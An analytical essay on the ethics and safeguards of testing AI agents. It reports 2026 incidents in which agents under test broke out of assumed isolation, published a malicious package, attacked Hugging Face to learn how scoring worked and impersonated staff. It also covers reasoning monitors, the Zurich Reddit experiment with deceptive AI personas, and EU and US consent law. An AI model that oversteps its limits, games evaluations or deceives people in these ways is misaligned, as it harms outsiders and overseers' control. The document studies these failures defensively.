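The agents misbehaved partly because the challenge was hard and some prompts wrongly led them to believe it had no solution within the rules. But they also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

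### Assumed and verified isolation

| | Anthropic and Irregular | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the testers believed | No internet access | No direct internet access | Full internet access |
| Who first noticed | Anthropic, in old records | Hugging Face | AISI's security staff |
| How the main third parties learned | Anthropic told them, at least 12 weeks after the earliest break-in | Hugging Face saw the attack, and learned its source nine days after it began | AISI and GitHub told them, after AISI had stopped the runs |

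Anthropic could have discovered its open connection before the first run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, and it lists this kind of check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The same check would not have prevented OpenAI's incident, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents exploited unknown flaws. Testers therefore also need a person or an automated monitor to watch the agents during the run. No monitor of the agents' reasoning was running during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current one would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though that estimate may be generous because the company has improved its monitoring with hindsight.

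Testers who believe a test is isolated are less careful about everything else. At Anthropic and Irregular, this belief also misled the agents. The agent that published the malicious package reasoned early on that doing so would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, as its instructions stated. The prompts didn't limit where to search for the flag, and Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted systems would probably have kept the agents off the internet.

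AISI, by contrast, knew that its agents could contact anyone, and could have limited the sites they reached or monitored the runs in real time. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its advantage was that the people running the test immediately understood an alert about outside traffic and began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes.

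The bank's shadow run is also harmless only if the agent is isolated and cannot pay anyone. Before the run, testers could try to send a penny from the agent's environment to an account the bank controls. During the run, they should watch the payment network's records as well as the agent's log. They should also check every invented account number in their test cases, since one might belong to a real person.

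### Pauses and new safeguards

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly paused its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused riskier environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Reuters reported on 31 August that outside testing had resumed. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes new safeguards, including a system that blocks unexpected internet access and alerts the people in charge. Some high-risk training environments were still waiting for manual review, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

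OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, locked away the model that had led the attack and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It now requires agents' reasoning to be monitored whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI left a significant number of other workloads paused until it could move them to stricter environments.

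AISI no longer grants internet access by default, so its testers must justify each use. It is also introducing live monitoring and a check that each task can be solved within the rules. The check addresses a cause shared by the AISI and OpenAI incidents. Of the tasks discussed on OpenAI's message board during the attack, 93% came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

Safeguards can also change what a test measures. When OpenAI gave a model the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. That is good for customers, but a tester who wants to know what the model could do for a determined attacker can't leave all the safeguards on. Bloomberg reports that Lahav and AISI both see a case for controlled internet access in some tests. Access to a short list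 of necessary sites, with live monitoring, seems a reasonable compromise, although an agent might still misuse a permitted site.

After the summer's incidents, three more followed in October. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes how agents probed the research organisation's site and impersonated its staff, though they accessed no private data. Another company, Trajectory Labs, was running the agents in an evaluation of alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Rules that apply only to hacking tests would not cover such an evaluation.

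### What incident reports can show

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of harm can occur. After July 2026, it was clear that intending to seal off a test does not guarantee that it is harmless to outsiders. Other testers can also use the reports to look for specific faults, such as a fictional company with a real company's name.

These cases do not show how often such harm occurs. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten in 122, or about one in twelve. The nearly 2,000-fold difference does not measure how much more dangerous AISI's agents were, because the two sets of runs were so different. Anthropic searched a varied archive for runs in which the model might have got online, and did not publish how many had an open connection. AISI ran one difficult challenge and gave every agent internet access.

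Even AISI's rate depends on which models' runs are counted. AISI reported unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. By the rule of three, finding none in 44 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 7%. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

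It is even harder to work out a rate from the Hugging Face figures. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched joined the attack, which is a few per cent at most. But METR also counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of those quickly joined in. Both percentages describe a single chain of events, so they can't be used to predict how often a new test would start another.

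An incident also becomes public only if testers notice it and choose to publish it. Suppose testers publish ten incidents. If they ran a million tests and every incident became public, the rate is one in 100,000. If they ran 100,000 tests and only one incident in ten became public, the rate is one in 1,000. Outsiders usually know neither the number of tests nor the share of incidents that become public. Lowenstein Sandler rightly argues in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

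Independent investigators can improve the evidence, but they may not control the scope of their investigation. OpenAI limited METR's to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR had so many records to read that it had to delegate much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR did not notice these agents lying but could not rule it out.

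First accounts may also change. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, but METR later concluded that the main purpose was to learn how the scoring worked. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said that only its newest model had stopped after finding that a target was real, but warned that three isolated incidents could not establish a trend. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned of "misalignment of this severity", and it added a test with a deliberately misconfigured task.

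METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To show how often incidents happen, testers would also have to publish how many runs they carried out, how many had a working connection to the outside, and how many of those connected runs anyone had checked.

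## Who bears the harm, and who may consent to it

Hugging Face bore part of the harm from a test it had not agreed to and did not know about. Even when a test goes as planned, the people who would be harmed by an agent's mistake rarely chose the test's design.

| Design | Who is exposed | Who loses if the agent is worse than people | Who loses if it is better | Who can stop the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
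| Replay | Nobody, apart from the use of their records | Nobody before release | Everyone who gets the staff's decisions in the meantime | The operator |
| Shadow evaluation | Nobody, apart from the use of their data | Nobody before release | Everyone who gets the staff's decisions in the meantime | The operator |
| Approval pilot | People whose cases go to the agent | Those whose bad proposals get past the approver | Those whose good proposals the approver rejects or delays | The operator, and the approver for a single action |
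| Canary release | People in the small share | The same people, and anyone their cases affect | Everyone outside the share | The operator |
| Live split | Everyone in the trial | The agent's group, and anyone their cases affect | The staff's group | The operator, or a monitoring board if there is one |

Customers can at most withdraw their own cases, and only if someone has told them about the test. A third party, such as the seller of a house whose buyer's deposit arrives late, cannot stop any of these tests. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems by defending itself, not because OpenAI had given it a way to object.

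### Losses outside the test

A shadow evaluation harms nobody directly, but customers still bear the staff's mistakes while it runs. In the bank's ten-day run, staff made 60 fraudulent payments that the agent would have refused. Staff also refused 300 requests that the agent would have paid. If only 20 of those were fraudulent, the agent would have made 40 fewer fraudulent payments than the staff, and another 90 days in shadow would leave 360 more customers defrauded than switching to the agent. If 100 were fraudulent, the agent would have made 40 more, and the same 90 days would spare 360 customers. The bank doesn't know how many were fraudulent while it waits, so extending the shadow run isn't automatically the cautious choice, though it can easily seem so because nobody will blame the test for frauds that staff would have paid anyway.

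A fault that the shadow run misses exposes every customer to harm after full release. Suppose a bank's agent sends a payment twice whenever the confirmation is late, which happens in one request in 100. The shadow run misses this fault because the testers' simulated confirmations always arrive on time. If the bank then gives the agent all 1,000 daily requests, ten customers a day pay twice. If complaints take five days to arrive, about 50 customers have paid twice before the first complaint. In a canary release with ten requests a day, the fault would appear about once in ten days, and one or two customers would pay twice before the first complaint. Skipping the canary release therefore spares a few customers during the test but may harm many more afterwards.

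### Equipoise

Because a doctor owes each patient the best care available, medicine limits when researchers may let chance determine a patient's treatment. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed that a trial may begin when experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better, even if the individual doctor leans to one side, and that researchers should design it to settle the disagreement. He called this standard clinical equipoise. A stricter standard, which he called theoretical equipoise, allows a doctor to take part only while she has no preference at all, since otherwise she would be sending half her patients to a treatment she believes is worse. Freedman objected that this state hardly ever lasts. One striking case could give her a preference, and the trial would end before anyone had learned anything from it.

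By this standard, the job-interview trial in the Philippines was easy to justify. The company's recruiters disagreed about whether the AI would lead to more job offers or fewer, and the larger group turned out to be wrong. The bank could also claim equipoise about fraud after its shadow run, when the change in fraudulent payments could have been anywhere from −60 to +240. It then paid a random 100 of the disputed refusals, which narrowed the range to between −45 and −7, and it could no longer claim equipoise. Continuing to send requests to staff for the sake of the experiment would require another reason, such as doubt about how the agent treats honest customers.

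Equipoise fits less well when a company gains from the experiment instead of the patient. Suppose staff review costs the bank £4 a request and the agent costs 10p, but the agent lets through one more fraud in every 1,000 requests, at £2,000 each. Customers lose an extra £2 a request on average, and the bank saves £3.90. The bank would profit from the agent even if it knew the agent was worse for customers. It could truthfully say that it did not know whether the agent was better "overall", because cost is part of the total. The relevant uncertainty is whether the agent is better for the people exposed, so the bank should not count its own savings.

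The same problem affects non-inferiority margins. Doctors accept a new treatment that may be slightly less effective when it has another advantage for the patient, such as fewer side effects. If the agent's advantage is a lower wage bill, customers take on the risk and the bank gets the benefit. The bank could change this by passing on some of the savings to customers, or by refunding victims, which in the example would still leave it £1.90 better off per request.

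It is also hard to say whose disagreement counts. Many doctors with no stake in a drug can judge the evidence for it, but the people who know most about a payment agent usually work for the vendor or the bank. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody rejected the principle even for medicine in *A Critique of Clinical Equipoise* (2003). They argued that a researcher is not the patient's doctor and does not owe her the best treatment, only protection from exploitation and excessive risk. That view suits a bank better, since its staff never promised customers the best possible decision, but it puts more weight on limiting harm and asking for consent.

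### Do people object to experiments?

Companies seldom ask customers for consent before experimenting on them. Large technology firms run tens of thousands of experiments a year, according to *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research*, and most customers do not notice. Those who do often complain. The educational publisher Pearson drew criticism for randomly varying the encouraging messages in its mathematics and computer science software, although nobody seems to have objected when no students received them. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems than those who did.

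That example comes from Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that he printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, some that he put up posters, and others that he randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35, and the experiment 2.74.

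Participants also applied different standards to consent. In the four studies where the researchers sorted the written comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy applied to everyone made the same complaint, though nobody had asked the people affected by the policy either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) gave a different explanation in *Experimentation Aversion*. If 30% of guests cannot eat a dessert with milk and a different 30% cannot eat one with peanuts, an experiment that hands out the two at random is objectionable to 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments. Their six studies of corporate experiments, in *Critical Condition*, had found that an experiment was, if anything, more acceptable than the worst policy in it.

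The results are consistent with this explanation. In Meyer and colleagues' scenario about autonomous vehicles, 11.5% objected to one policy, 19% to the other and 28% to the experiment. If no one objected to both policies, 30.5% would object to at least one, which is enough to account for all the objections to the experiment. But each participant rated only one option, so nobody could check directly how many objected to both policies. Dietvorst and colleagues paired the ratings of different people, using a correlation they had measured in a new sample, and estimated an average of 3.44 for the less acceptable policy and 3.48 for the experiment. They did not reanalyse the hospital scenario, which they thought unfair because only the experiment showed the director withholding an available life-saving measure.

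In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then had 1,955 people rate all three options.

| Scenario | Average rating of each person's less-liked policy | Average rating of the experiment | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked it worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety reminders | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood-pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
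| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four scenarios, people rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. The results for genetic testing and retirement plans are the most convincing, because Heck and colleagues chose those scenarios to suit their critics. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. So some people object to experimenting itself, though more than a third ranked the experiment best.

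Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* presents work by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis that found no general aversion to experiments. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that long descriptions of the hospitals may have tired the participants, and that such null results cannot show that the effect is "neither generalizable nor robust".

The autonomous vehicle scenario, the exception in the table, may be the most relevant to tests of agents because it is the only one of the five about machines that act. In that scenario, people's doubts about the policies outweighed any dislike of the experiment. If customers object to a live split mainly because they do not want a machine deciding about their money, giving the agent every request would bother them more. However, the people rating these scenarios had nothing at stake, and none of the scenarios involved an agent that might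 send someone's savings to a fraudster.

The surveys show how an organisation can avoid complaints by not running tests. *Terracotta*, a paper on a tool for classroom experiments, points out that a teacher who tries something new on the whole class exposes students to the same risk as an experiment would, and learns less from it. Meyer (2019) went further in a talk on her team's research, arguing that organisations with captive audiences often have an ethical obligation to experiment. That argument is strong when both options are ordinary and the harm is slight, but it doesn't justify experimenting without asking for consent when one option could do irreversible harm.

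### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers have long run field experiments without consent. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* traces the practice in political science to the 1920s, when a researcher in Chicago randomly chose which districts' residents would receive information about registering to vote. Such information is hard to object to, but a much more intrusive experiment became public in 2025.

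From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum whose members post an opinion and invite others to change it. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, the model posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts to tailor the argument to them. The users did not know the comments came from AI, and the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards and told the members in April 2025.

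The researchers argued that asking for consent would have spoiled the measurement, since people may argue differently with something they know to be a machine. Their draft reported that the model changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did, and that figure might indeed have been different if users had been warned. But needing deception to get a result doesn't entitle anyone to deceive people. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish, so the users had been deceived without even a finished study to show for it.

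This was nominally an approval pilot, because the researchers said they had read every comment before posting it. But the approvers were also the experimenters, and they approved the invented rape victim. In a prompt quoted in the press, the researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent, so it had no reason to question consent either. Deleting the comments later could not undo the experience of a member who had confided in a supposed fellow victim.

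The university's ethics committee had seen the plan and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators would have been the users' best protection, because they knew the forum and could have refused to allow the experiment.

OpenAI had used the same forum in a milder way. It had its models write replies to existing posts, left them unpublished, and asked paid raters to compare them with human replies. This resembles replay and has the same weakness. The raters do not hold the opinion being challenged, so the test measures how persuasive an argument looks rather than whether it changes a mind. As a middle course, the Zurich team could have asked the moderators for permission to announce that AI would run some unnamed accounts for a few months, and let members opt out. Suspicion would probably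 have made both human and AI commenters less successful, but the comparison between them could still have been valid.

### Testing in real-world conditions under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes consent a legal condition of some live tests. The Act generally exempts research and testing before release, but Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from that exemption (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 60 governs such tests of high-risk systems outside regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised testing schemes.

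The developer must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. According to The Art of Service's summary, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within thirty days, unless national law requires express permission. The test may last six months and be extended once by up to six more, and qualified people must oversee it. If a serious incident occurs, the developer must report it and either reduce the danger at once or suspend the test.

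Article 61, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, requires that people know a test's purpose, possible inconvenience and expected duration before they consent to take part. They must also know that they can refuse or leave without giving a reason or being worse off for it, and how to ask for the AI system's decision to be reversed. In police tests, the developer may proceed without consent if seeking it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

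If people have a right to refuse without suffering for it, a human route must stay open, and this affects whom the results cover. In the Philippine trial, 22% of the applicants who had a choice did not choose the AI. If such people refused to take part in a European trial, its results would not cover them. At the bank, asking for consent could skew the sample towards fraud victims, because a fraudster coaching a customer would tell her to agree if he thought the agent was easier to fool than the staff.

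Article 60 also makes the developer liable, under existing EU and national law, for damage caused during the test, including damage to outsiders. It creates no new ground for a claim, so a victim must rely on those existing laws and may have to prove fault.

### Decisions that people can reverse and disregard

myctrl.tools' *Article 60.4(k)* requires that people be able to have the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "effectively reversed and disregarded". The Act does not define "effectively", so whether a test involving irreversible actions meets this requirement may depend on how the word is interpreted.

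A shadow evaluation meets the condition because nobody acts on the agent's decisions. An approval pilot meets it until the approver confirms the action. In a live split, the bank could reverse most refusals by paying the next day, but this would not help a customer who had lost a house in the meantime. If the bank held each payment for a day, staff could also cancel it before it had any effect.

A payment that leaves the account immediately is harder to classify. The bank can refund the customer, but Zhai and colleagues would call this compensation, because the fraudster still has the money. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141* presents the reversibility condition as one of several safeguards for the people in a test, so a regulator might accept a full and automatic refund as an effective reversal. A regulator could not read the condition that way for a blood thinner the patient has already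 swallowed.

On the natural reading, then, a developer may not run a live test of a truly irreversible action before release. Once the system is on the market, however, Article 60 no longer applies, and the agent may take such actions under the ordinary rules for high-risk systems, which require human oversight but not each person's consent. The first people to face the agent's irreversible decisions could therefore be ordinary customers who were not asked for consent. There is some reason for this, because a released system has to meet requirements that a prototype does not. Still, the condition postpones the first exposure without necessarily making it safer. A developer could reduce the danger with a canary release, but the Act does not require one.

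### Scope and dates after the 2026 amendments

Article 60 originally covered only the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and access to public benefits. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices. For vehicles, aircraft and other products in Section B, the Omnibus added Article 60a, which lets each member state set up its own testing framework. These frameworks must include most of Article 60's conditions, such as consent, but need not include the one on reversal.

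| Agent | Likely position in the Act | Consent to a live test before release | Reversible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interviewer | Annex III | Required | Required |
| Prescription renewal agent | Annex I, Section A, if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Required | Required |
| Self-driving car | Annex I, Section B | Required | Not required by Article 60a |
| The bank's payment agent | Probably not high-risk | Not required by Article 60 | Not required by Article 60 |

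The recital on Article 60a does not explain why the article leaves out the reversal condition, but the condition would be hard to apply to cars because a collision cannot be reversed. The frameworks must still ensure a high level of protection for health and safety. Consent offers only limited protection here, because a passenger can agree to the test but a pedestrian in front of the car cannot.

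The bank's agent probably falls outside Annex III, because the nearest entry covers credit scoring and expressly excludes fraud detection. Data protection law still gives customers some protection, both in tests and in ordinary use. When a bank is allowed to make a significant decision by purely automated means, it must usually let the customer contest the decision and have a person review it. That right comes too late for a customer whose payment has already gone to a fraudster.

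A shadow evaluation, such as a silent trial in a working hospital, could well count as testing in real-world conditions, and the Act requires consent from the "subjects", meaning people who participate. It is unclear whether a patient participates when software reads her scan and nobody sees the result. If she does, the Act requires the same consent for a silent trial as for one in which the software chooses her treatment.

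The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and the new testing provisions have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. But the Omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The postponed rules include those on which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear how strictly Article 60 binds anyone before then. In the meantime, a developer who wants to avoid asking for consent has an incentive to call a system finished and release it. Like many of the survey participants, the Act requires consent for an experiment but not for a policy that applies to everyone.

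### American rules on human subjects

In the United States, whether researchers must ask for consent depends mainly on who pays for a study and why. The Common Rule, a federal regulation, covers research with human subjects that a federal agency conducts or supports. It requires approval from an ethics panel, called an institutional review board, and normally informed consent. The board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver. The Zurich team could have reasonably argued that asking for consent was impracticable, but a board should have doubted that false accounts of rape posed minimal risk to a forum that may include victims.

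A bank that tests its own agent with its own money falls outside the Common Rule. Whatever the funding, an organisation that only wants to improve its own service can say that it is not doing research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Meyer and colleagues note that hospitals often classify projects like the badges and posters as quality improvement, which needs neither a review board nor consent under the federal rules.

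In a 2012 experiment on emotions, Facebook changed how many positive and negative posts nearly 700,000 users saw, and measured the mood of what they wrote. Two of the three researchers had ties to Cornell University, whose review board decided that the project did not need its approval because Facebook had run the experiment itself and the university's researchers had only worked with the results. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that users are also rarely aware of the message tests that health researchers run through social media platforms.

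Some consent rules apply regardless of who funds the research. Maryland applies the federal standards to all human-subjects research in the state, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for clinical investigations of drugs and medical devices. The FDA rules would cover some medical agents, but not an agent that pays strangers or collects debts. The same live split could therefore require consent if a university ran it with a federal grant but not if a lender ran it for profit, although the borrowers would face the same risk.

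### Compensation and insurance

People who never agreed to a risk may still have a claim once it has harmed them. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* includes what researchers owe to participants harmed by their experiments in its list of six ethical problems of field trials. EU rules on drug trials offer a model, because they require member states to ensure that a compensation scheme exists, through insurance or a guarantee. The same applies to clinical investigations of medical devices. Article 60 of the AI Act contains no such requirement. The Common Rule requires only that the consent form for riskier studies state whether any compensation is available.

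Compensation would be cheap for the bank. In the small test that paid 100 disputed refusals, ten payments went to fraudsters. Refunding the victims would cost £20,000, at £2,000 each. British banks already have to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into a transfer, up to £85,000 a claim, but they recover half of the refund from the bank that received the money. So unless the testing bank waived its claim, other banks that had no part in the experiment would pay £10,000 of its cost.

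Compensation works well for lost money, but poorly for a lost house and not at all for a death, so a promise of compensation can't justify the same experiment for prescriptions. It also reaches only people who know that they were harmed and by what. A borrower who missed a later payment after an AI's calls probably wouldn't connect this to having been randomly assigned to receive them.

Liability insurance makes it more likely that money will be available to compensate people who are harmed, but it usually pays only when the insured organisation is legally liable, subject to the policy's limits and exclusions. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, so an operator's existing policy may not cover an agent.

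Insurers also need the evidence the test is meant to produce. Suppose the agent has misdirected no payments in 10,000 shadow requests. By the rule of three, its error rate could be anything from zero to 3 in 10,000. At £2,000 an error, the expected loss is between zero and 60p a request, or up to £600 a day. Charging for the top of that range may make a useful test of a good agent too expensive, but with so little evidence about the agent, a low premium may not cover the losses.

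### Contracts, and people who never signed them

A guide to agent pilots on the legal site Mondaq recommends that the customer and vendor agree on what the agent may do, up to what amount, and which events should pause or end the pilot. It also recommends requiring logs detailed enough to reconstruct each action, and forbidding the vendor to widen the agent's powers without written approval. These terms can prevent some harm. For example, a procurement agent that may draft orders but not send them cannot buy the wrong thing. The guide also recommends measuring how many errors human reviewers catch, which the Utah pilot did not do.

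It warns, however, that contract terms generally "allocate the consequences of a failure" and do not prevent it. They also allocate those consequences among the people who signed. In Utah, the company promised to cover the state's losses but not those of patients. A bank and its vendor might similarly agree on who pays if the agent delays a deposit, yet both refuse to pay the seller whose sale falls through.

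At most, the seller may be able to sue. Compensation and insurance can help her only after the sale has collapsed, and she doesn't take part in negotiating the contract. Nobody can ask for her individual consent either, because the bank doesn't know who she is until a buyer requests the transfer. The organisations whose systems agents attacked in 2026 were in the same position, because the testers did not expect their agents to reach anyone.

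Someone can speak for such people as a group. Researchers who want to release gene-drive organisms, which spread an altered gene through a wild population, cannot ask everyone in the area for individual consent, so they turn to community engagement. The bank could put its plan to a panel that includes a consumer group and a representative of home sellers. The panel would need the power to refuse the test, or at least to exclude certain cases, and would need to see the results while the test was running. Otherwise its role would be only advisory, like that of Zurich's ethics committee.

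Testers can also keep foreseeable third parties out of the test. The bank can have its staff keep deciding on house deposits, but it then learns nothing about how the agent would handle them. Before letting the agent decide on deposits, the bank would need another test, perhaps one in which staff could step in before the sale was due to complete and release any payment the agent had refused.
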